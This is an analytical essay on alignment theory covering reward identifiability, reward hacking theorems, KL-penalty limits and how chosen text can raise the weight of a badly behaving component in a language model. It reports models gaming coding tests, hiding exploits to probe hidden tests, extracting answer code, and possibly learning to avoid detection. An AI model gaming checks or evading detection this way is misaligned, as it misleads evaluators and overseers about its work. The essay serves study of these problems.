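The result that a reward and its negative explain behaviour about equally simply doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward R explain Alice's behaviour, so do −R and the planner that does the opposite of p. The second pair is about as short as the first, because a program needs no more code to minimise a penalty than to maximise a reward. Judged by simplicity alone, what Alice wants and the exact reverse are therefore about equally likely.

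Adding running time to the measure of complexity doesn't make simplicity a sufficient criterion, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a mixture, using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest, can still meet the requirement. They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few will be enough, which looks reasonable, since assuming that people get what they want more often than chance already rules out the negated pair.

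### When the planner is known

Suppose the learner does know the planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards the learner still can't tell apart with unlimited data. In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, the odds that a person chooses one action over another grow exponentially with its advantage. The entries below leave out rewards for events that can't happen.

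| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-noisy choices between pieces of behaviour | Nothing |
| Error-free choices between pieces of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward |

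Potential shaping changes a reward R(s, a, s′), for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, into

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. Each state pays a bonus on arrival and takes it back on departure, so over a whole journey the changes cancel except for a fixed amount set by the starting point.

In the last two rows, noisy choices counterintuitively reveal more than perfectly accurate ones, because the error rate shows how much better one option is. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, the gap between them is one unit on the model's scale. Someone who never errs reveals only which option is better.

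Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues define ambiguity as harmless for a purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. Most of the data sources they study meet this criterion when the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment the data came from, but error-free comparisons don't. For example, if we know only that someone prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing, we can't tell whether they would give up a certain £40 for a 50% chance of £100.

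Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the data determine only that its average reward is 5. Then A could be worth 10 and B 0, A 0 and B 10, or A 1,005 and B −995. If the action leads to A nine times out of ten after deployment, its true value is 9, 1 or 805, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, the learned reward can take any value. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action, and it doesn't cover learners that see people choose directly between A and B, so it is a good reason to collect such comparisons.

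Economists have long studied a version of this problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find but only |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, so assumptions must supply the other |S|. Alice's single decision has two unknown rewards and one independent choice probability. Her beliefs are also unknown, and we need them to tell whether she is motivated by money or love. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Bob probably doesn't have the tens, so under this assumption we would infer that Alice wants money, which would be wrong if she has misread him.

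All these results assume a correct model of the person. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate accept that the standard models are wrong in most applications and ask how wrong each can be before the inference fails. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between reward and behaviour from cases where the reward is already known. This adds the new type of evidence that an identifiability problem requires, but somebody has to supply the known rewards. People's mistakes in those cases must also resemble their mistakes in the cases where the reward is unknown.

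### Alignment dimension

Even when the feedback is accurate, a learner may need too much of it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that leaves a language model unchanged, samples k answers to each prompt and returns one. It learns which to return from m prompts, each with k sampled answers marked good or bad. The marks come from an unknown true reward that belongs to a known class of candidates, and each sampled answer has at least a fixed chance γ of being good. The class is learnable if, for any target rate of bad choices, some finite k and m are enough to reach it.

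Whether a class of rewards is learnable depends on its alignment dimension. A triple is a prompt with two possible answers. The class shatters a set of d triples if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to choose one answer from every triple, some reward in the class marks all the chosen answers good and all the others bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d triples, or infinity if there is no largest d.

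Suppose an answer is acceptable if it contains no more than a certain number of insults, and the limit varies by prompt and is unknown to the learner. There are infinitely many limits to learn, yet the dimension is 0, because an answer with more insults can never be good while one with fewer is bad. Without any training data, the learner can sample enough answers that at least one is almost certainly good, then return the one with the fewest insults. So a learner can choose well without knowing the reward, as long as it can settle the conflicts between pairs of answers.

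If the dimension is infinite, no method works. The proof is an adversary argument like the one for the unsorted list:

1. Choose at least 4mk² shattered pairs and toss a coin for each to decide which answer is good. Because the class shatters the pairs, it contains a reward that matches the tosses.
2. Let the language model pick its answers evenly from these pairs, so that half of what it produces is good.
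3. The training data contain mk answers, so they reveal at most mk of the tosses.
4. In a new test, the chance that all k answers come from pairs whose toss is still unknown is at least 1 − mk²/d, which is at least 3/4.
5. In that event, whatever the method picks is bad with probability 1/2, so on average it fails at least 3/8 of the time.

With 10,000 prompts and 11 answers to each, about 4.8 million such pairs are enough to defeat every learner.

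If the dimension d is finite, the learner can find a good answer by training a comparator to tell the good answer from the bad one in a mixed pair, then running a tournament among the k candidates. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, each good answer beats all the bad ones, so no bad answer can match its score. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) training prompts are enough for a failure rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ.

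The lower and upper bounds on the number of training prompts are far apart. If d = 1,000, half the sampled answers are good and the tolerated failure rate is 1/16, seven candidates per prompt are enough. The lower bound is then about 5 training prompts, and the upper bound is about 800,000. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how many are needed.

Real systems never have an infinite dimension, because prompts and answers have a maximum length and so there are finitely many pairs. The theorem doesn't specify how large the dimension is compared with the data, which is what matters in practice. A flexible class is more likely to contain the true reward but tends to have a higher dimension. As in Nayebi's hard case, the judgements to be learned are also unrelated to each other, whereas human judgements are related. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the marks are correct, which removes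 the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

### Many people at once

Alice has one set of wants, but a chatbot's users want different things. Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to score well on that model. In *Position*, a workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim that such a system faces a trilemma because it cannot simultaneously represent diverse human values, stay computationally tractable, and be robust to attacks and changing conditions. They say they prove that achieving both representation and robustness for a global population takes on the order of 2ᵈ operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context.

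The paper contains no such proof. According to its introduction, the proof is in section 5, but that section discusses implications, and the trilemma appears only as an "Informal Trilemma Statement". The limitations section refers to "complexity sketches". The main formula is also problematic because it divides the required computation by n, which Sahoo and colleagues use elsewhere for population size. If n has the same meaning here, alignment would take less computation for larger populations.

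Their definitions don't support the claim either. A system counts as representative if the reward model's estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the truth. An opinion poll can meet this standard. If people score a system between 0 and 1, about 38,000 randomly chosen respondents are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the population. About 107,000 are enough to do this for a million candidate systems at once. The definition also doesn't require that anyone like the system, so a system that everyone scored 0 would be representative if the reward model estimated its average accurately.

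The paper defines robustness as the average value staying above some minimum with probability 1 − δ when a disturbance is drawn at random. But its argument for intractability concerns the worst possible disturbance, which is a different and much harder problem. A chatbot that gives the same polite refusal to every prompt takes little compute, a poll can measure its value, and hostile prompts don't change what it does. If the minimum is low enough for a refusal to pass, this chatbot meets all three conditions. A sound theorem would need at least a minimum that rules out useless systems.

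Sahoo and colleagues report that typical training uses a few thousand comparisons from similar annotators, and that majority voting then drowns out minority views. They also cite a proof by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that a single reward can't capture diverse preferences. These practical concerns are good reasons to recruit more varied annotators and to model groups separately, but they don't show that the resources required grow exponentially.

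### Assumptions that people share

People infer what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to human observers too, and they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This makes the theorem much less discouraging, because a working set of assumptions already exists. It is unclear whether an AI system can acquire them.

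Human text is a promising source. It records what people do, along with a great deal of commentary on why they did it, what they regretted and which of their choices were stupid. Strictly, this commentary is also behaviour, and Alice's claim that she wanted the money is one more action to explain. But a language model that predicts such commentary well must have learned a good deal about how people interpret each other. The remaining assumption is then short, namely that the interpretations people generally give can be trusted. This is the kind of pointer that Nayebi and his commenter argued about. It doesn't settle cases where the interpretations conflict, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

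The tests so far are small, and their results are mixed. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), language models infer which restaurant an agent prefers from how it moves when some restaurants are closed. The models also act as the planner, estimating how likely each move would be under each preference. The method drew sensible conclusions, but restaurant choice is an easy case because people rarely walk towards food they dislike. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) sets a harder task, in which a model sees the choices of a simulated person who is averse to disappointment and then recommends choices for new budgets. The model learned some preferences reliably but persistently failed to learn others.

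*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or scored surprisingly low, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This is evidence against using a model's own choices as a substitute for a person's. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can infer what a particular person wants, because someone can read a friend's motives accurately without sharing them.

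## Optimising an imperfect reward

Any reward that a system infers from people will be at least slightly wrong, and training pushes the system to score as highly as it can on this proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to improve it. The harm a proxy does depends on the size of its errors and on whether optimisation leads the system towards them.

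### Proxies that no policy can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. For a given environment and set of policies, this means that the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected totals under the two rewards.

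Suppose a household robot has three possible policies. The true reward is the number of rooms it cleans, and the proxy reward is 1 if the whole house is clean and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and follow A or C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot can only choose A, B or C, the proxy is unhackable, because the only way to raise it is to switch to A, which is also best by the true reward. Adding the coin toss as a fourth option makes the proxy hackable, because switching from B to the coin raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5. If the robot could randomise only between B and C, every mixture would score 0 on the proxy, so the proxy would still be unhackable even with randomness.

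Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward increases in one fixed direction in the space of policies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem requires only that small steps be possible in every direction, so it still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

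A finite set of policies has gaps between its members. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They start from the true reward and change it gradually until two policies that used to differ first tie. (Two policies aren't enough for this, since a proxy can only rank them the same way, tie them or reverse them, but three as different as A, B and C are.)

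Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the first claim, but it doesn't follow that optimising these rewards is unsafe. They call a proxy hackable if it ever reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, however small the difference, so a proxy that is wrong by a trillionth in one state can be hackable. If the proxy and the true reward give every policy values within ε of each other, the best policy by the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best policy by the true reward, which may be a negligible loss. The theorem also proves only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will produce it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it does little harm if the dishwashing reward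 undervalues that policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a softer definition of hacking, which occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The cleaning proxy passes this test even with the coin toss, because a robot that fully maximises it cleans the whole house. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable under it.

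### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that are right about the attributes they include but leave others out. In its model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is always better, but a resource constraint limits how much of them is possible at once. People give a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

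Their example is a system that recommends online content. Total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only the first two into the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As it moves resources towards the proxy, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20. If it continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07, the others at 0, and the total at 14.1, which is less than at the start.

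Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the exact conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. A simpler example shows both conditions. Suppose engagement of x caps well-being at −x², and the proxy counts only engagement. The sum of engagement and well-being is then at most x − x², which is 0.25 at x = 0.5, 0 at x = 1 and −90 at x = 10.

- Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. If engagement of x cost only x/2 of well-being, the total would be x/2, and more optimisation would always help.
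- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being could not go below −1, engagement would stop at 1 and the total at 0, which is no worse than at the start.

The first condition holds, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it requires, and the attributes' effects add up separately. That is plausible for many things people value. The second condition depends on facts about the world and can fail. A recommendation system can do only limited damage before users leave, whereas a more powerful system could push omitted attributes much lower.

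They also prove that several remedies work. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. If people can replace the proxy at regular intervals but the robot may behave as badly as possible in between, the best guarantee is zero, which people get by switching the robot off at once. If the robot is instead efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of an omitted attribute than its gain on the proxy requires, each step increases true value, as long as the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource and the robot moves slowly compared with the updates. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start but become the wrong one once all four attributes reach 5. If the robot holds every attribute constant except the most and the least valuable at each step,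 it converges to the best possible state.

Each remedy requires somebody to supply information the proxy left out. The robot can't hold an attribute constant if it doesn't know about it, and people can't choose the right proxy unless they can compare everything they care about. But they only have to compare these things in the current state, which is much easier than writing down a complete objective in advance.

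### Penalties for departing from the original model

Developers who train language models with human feedback usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model π and the original π₀ give to each answer x:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

Training then maximises E[U] − β·KL, where U is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. They find that whether the penalty protects V depends on the tails of X, meaning how quickly the probability of large errors shrinks as the errors get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

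Suppose the probability that an answer from the original model scores above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Answers above 1,000 then come up once in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that instead produces answers above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Using even rarer, higher-scoring answers can make the KL penalty arbitrarily small for the same gain. If the scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

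If the extreme scores come from errors, the second policy's average true value is almost the same as the original model's, even though its proxy reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, which could still raise the true value V.

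Their positive theorem covers light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. As the penalty weakens, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit. The last step of the printed proof assumes this conclusion, but it can be proved directly when the tails are thinner than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution are. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where β is the weight of the penalty and the reward U is the sum of the error X and the true value V. This factor is the product of e^(X/β) and e^(V/β). If X and V are independent, the second factor raises V regardless of how the first changes X.

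Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that a model reads) with each of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random text and for Starling on Llama's text, but the plots for Starling on random text were ambiguous. Finally, they searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.026 with a KL divergence of 13 nats, a far smaller gain than heavy tails can allow for that divergence.

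This is a direct test of the theorem's condition, and few hardness results in this field have had one. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers two small models and measures the tails of the whole reward U, while the theorem concerns the error X. A sample of 30,000 is also too small to show much about events that happen once in a billion, and the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

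The result also seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true performance falls when a policy optimises a small reward model too hard. That shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not independent. In one of their examples, V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and zero on average for every value of V, but an answer with a very high score almost always has a mediocre V and a large positive error. However strict the selection, the average V never gets much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because selection favours the upper end of the range.) The protective theorem therefore fails in practice because its independence condition isn't met, and the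 heavy-tailed one hasn't been shown to apply.

### Low average error

Developers normally judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, examines when a low training error guarantees good behaviour. If every possible answer appears in the data with probability at least p, and the average error is e, then no single answer can have an error above e/p. By the earlier argument, the policy that scores highest on the reward model therefore loses at most 2e/p. This guarantee is useful when p is not tiny, but if there are 2³⁰⁰ possible answers, p is at most 2⁻³⁰⁰ and the guarantee is worthless for any error a developer could achieve.

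The guarantee is loose, and it also gives little protection against harmful answers that are rare in the data. Suppose a harmful answer has probability one in a million. A reward model can overrate it by a full point and add only a millionth to its average error. If that extra point makes the harmful answer score highest, a system that maximises the reward will give it every time. Low average error therefore guarantees good behaviour only if the data cover the answers that optimisation can reach.

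*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a proxy reward that is wrong in only one state. An agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives M/20 in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. If M is 1,000 and a full cycle takes 10,000 steps, an agent that pursues the goal earns 0.1 per step on average, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 50 per step on the proxy and never reaches the goal. If the intermediate state appeared once in 10,000 steps of training data, the proxy's average error would be 0.005.

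### Biased feedback and the bound in *Murphy's Laws*

A different worry is that the feedback itself is wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, assumes that human comparisons are biased in a fraction α of situations, the hard ones. There are two possible worlds, with opposite true rewards in the hard situations. In one world, raters there pick the truly better action with probability ½ + ε, in the other with probability ½ − ε. If γ is the value at stake, every learner with n comparisons falls short, in at least one of the worlds, by at least

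(γ/4) · exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε².

The exponential in this bound makes the guaranteed gap shrink quickly as n grows, so the number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of η grows only like log(γ/η)/(αε²). With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, values that Gaikwad proposes for experiments, the bound falls to 1% of γ after about 4,000 comparisons. The result therefore doesn't prove that alignment needs exponentially many samples, though the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", makes it easy to read it that way.

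Gaikwad proposes a "calibration oracle" that flags the hard situations. The learner then takes a majority vote over the flagged comparisons. With the same values, this takes up to 23,000 comparisons, which is more than the lower bound for learners without an oracle, so the two theorems don't show that the oracle helps.

The definitions contain a deeper problem. Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and in a hard situation a is better in the first world while b is better in the second. In the first world, raters pick a 60% of the time. In the second, they pick the better action, b, only 40% of the time, so they still pick a 60% of the time. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two worlds, and the proof that the oracle is enough fails because it assumes that the data differ. Read literally, the setup is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a reward and its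 negative explain the same behaviour equally well.

Corrected feedback does remove this barrier. In this model the same sign applies to every hard situation, so one trustworthy judgement about any of them shows which world is real. A learner with a flag for hard situations could go straight to one, instead of needing about 100 random situations to come across it. Real biases come in many kinds, so each kind would need its own correction, and somebody has to know the right answer.

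### Reward hacking in current models

Researchers have found plenty of reward hacking in models of 2025 and 2026, mostly in coding, where a system can often pass the tests without doing the work. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every frontier model tried to hack hard programming tasks, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against it. The rates in other studies vary enormously with the test:

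| Study | Setting | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) | Tasks with tool use | From 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *SpecBench* (2026) | Kernel optimisation over many steps | 70.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex) to 84.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest hacking rate in one study and the highest in the other, so a hacking rate describes a model in a particular setting. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often on the kernel tasks, but its hacks opened larger gaps between proxy and real performance. In *SpecBench*, prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the average rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two versions but did not lower it in two others.

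METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task (by the time skilled people take) that a model completes half the time. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

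| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating runs removes all data for several of the most important long tasks, which is why the second interval extends past five working years. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how much a model cheats.

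Skalse and colleagues prove only that some policies do better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. Their results would be true even if no model had ever cheated, so the observed hacks don't confirm them and a 0% rate doesn't count against them. Each observed hack is an example of such a policy, but how often training leads to these policies is an empirical question. The data could support a theorem's relevance by showing that its conditions hold, but most of these studies don't examine those conditions.

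The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't explain the coding results, because a coding task typically gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and a bounded reward has no heavy tail. A simpler mechanism fits better. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a single task multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the ratio of honest solutions to cheats stays the same as in the original model. If the original model solves a task honestly one time in five and cheats one time in a million, almost every pass after training is honest. If it solves the task honestly one time in a million and cheats one time in a thousand, about 999 passes out of 1,000 are cheats. This agrees with the finding in *Coding or Cheating?* that, on hard problems, models obtain answers without deriving them. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on the harder of two coding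 benchmarks, apparently because the hack was harder to carry out.

*Countdown-Code* comes closest to testing the theory, because it records the true reward while small open models train on a proxy. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. The curves resemble those in the recommendation example, where true value rises with the proxy and then falls. In *SpecBench*, the gap between proxy and real performance similarly widens as agents get more steps. Neither study measures what resources the model moved away from honest work, so these results are consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account but don't show that it is the cause.

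Hacking also seems to make further hacking more likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle with the solution hidden where they could find it, and kept their memory between games. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had used it once was much more likely to use it again. None of the theorems above covers this, because they treat the set of available policies as fixed from the start.

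Developers usually repair the tasks in which they catch a model cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suspects that this leaves the hacks that are harder to catch. Its research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, calls for a theory of whether repeated repairs produce increasingly complex hacks. METR has a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. It finds Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was overt enough for OpenAI to notice, but says that a future model that seemed to misbehave much less might just have learned to avoid detection.

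## Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

METR's worry about Sol's successors depends on whether training removes a behaviour or only makes it rarer. The usual methods only make it rarer. With the KL penalty described above, for example, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential factor that can be tiny but is never zero.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training support-preserving if every answer that had a nonzero probability before training still has one afterwards. They count RLHF and related methods as support-preserving unless a method sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Their first theorem is that if the original model has a nonzero probability of answering a prompt harmfully, and training multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by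 some positive factor, then the trained model also has a nonzero probability of answering it harmfully. This follows because products and sums of positive numbers are positive.

This mostly restates the assumption, and a positive probability can be too small to matter. Suppose a model answers some prompt harmfully one time in a thousand, and training multiplies that probability by e⁻²⁰. If people sent the prompt a billion times a day, they would get a harmful answer about once every 16 months. Dutt and colleagues don't claim that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe. But the calculation holds the prompt fixed, and people can look for prompts that make a harmful answer more likely.

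### How text raises the weight of a bad component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions a small probability gives much less protection than this. They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over texts and split it into two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad one before the model has read anything. We can picture two authors, with a biased coin deciding which of them writes the whole text. Someone reading along can't see the coin, but can guess the author from the text so far, and the model's next sentence is a mixture weighted by that guess. After a text s, Bayes' rule gives

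odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence of the text is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊, so each sentence doubles the odds of P₋.

| Sentences read | Odds of the bad component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 25 | 34 to 1 | 97% |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

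If the bad component starts with weight α and each sentence multiplies its odds by r, it reaches even odds after about log(1/α)/log r sentences. When each sentence doubles the odds, a component with a starting weight of one in a million needs about 20 sentences. Training that cuts this weight to one in a trillion makes the component a million times rarer, but only raises the number of sentences to about 40.

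The theorem gives every sentence a behaviour score between −1 and 1 and has three conditions:

- The model is a mixture of this kind with α above zero.
- The bad component stays bad. Whatever text comes first, the expected score of its next sentence is at most γ, which is negative.
- The components stay distinguishable. When P₋ writes a text, the KL divergence between its next sentence and the one P₊ would write averages more than some fixed β, however long the text already is. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in the previous section.) In the example, β is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

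Then for every ε there is a text of about (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. The proof has four steps:

1. The evidence adds up, so a text of n sentences written by P₋ has an expected log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) above nβ.
2. Not every text can fall below the average, so at least one has P₊(s)/P₋(s) below e^(−nβ).
3. After that text, the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s).
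4. With n as in the formula, this difference is less than ε.

For α = 10⁻⁶, β = log 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 26 sentences. The number is more than 20 because the bad component has to dominate almost completely.

This result proves that a user can bring out the behaviour and gives an upper bound on how much text they need. For the developer, it is a hardness result that covers every training method that leaves α above zero. Wolf and colleagues extend it to some common safeguards. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best, the required text grows by only (log n)/β sentences, so choosing from 1,000 answers adds about ten sentences in the example. Fixed instructions at the start of a conversation increase the required text in proportion to their length. The model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for P₊, which the user has to outweigh.

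### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

Wolf and colleagues describe their result as applying, within their framework, to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but their conditions require more than that. For example, a model that ignores everything it has read and writes a bad sentence one time in a million always has a non-zero probability of behaving badly, yet no text makes it more likely to do so.

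This model doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't a mixture with α above zero. If a component with weight α wrote only bad sentences, the whole model would write twenty in a row with probability at least α. It does so with probability 10⁻¹²⁰, and the probability approaches zero for longer runs, so α must be zero. The theorem requires a component that persistently writes bad sentences, but support-preserving training guarantees only that occasional slips remain possible.

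Wolf and colleagues argue that a language model has a component that behaves badly whatever text comes before, because the model learns from many sources, some polite and some toxic. They treat its distribution as a weighted sum over these sources, which can be grouped into a good part and a bad part. This is reasonable for a model fresh from pretraining, but later training can do more than change the weights on these sources. Developers can train a model to behave well even after a long stretch of bad text, and to the extent that this works, the model has no such component.

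The total evidence also has to grow without limit. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence per sentence to shrink as the text gets longer, provided this condition holds. If the total grows with the square root of the length, the example needs about 400 sentences instead of 20. If the evidence per sentence shrinks faster, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the first sentence doubles the odds and the nth provides 1/n² as much evidence as the first. Then even an endless text multiplies the odds by at most about 3.1, and the probability of the bad component never exceeds about three in a million.

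The theorem covers the worst case, and the mixture model behaves very differently in the typical one. If texts came from the model's own distribution, the average weight of the bad component would stay at α, because a Bayesian posterior equals its prior on average. The chance that the weight ever reached one half would be at most 2α, or two in a million. Ordinary use would therefore hardly ever bring the behaviour out, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Somebody who chose text to bring it out would need a few dozen sentences. This is only a rough guide to real use, since people don't write the way the model does.

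### The experiments on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a stand-in for P₋ by fine-tuning the chat model Llama 2 13B on statements expressing a bad behaviour, such as disagreeableness. They used the unmodified chat model as P₊. The divergence between the two stayed at roughly 20 nats per sentence or more as the text grew, which satisfies the third condition with β of about 20.

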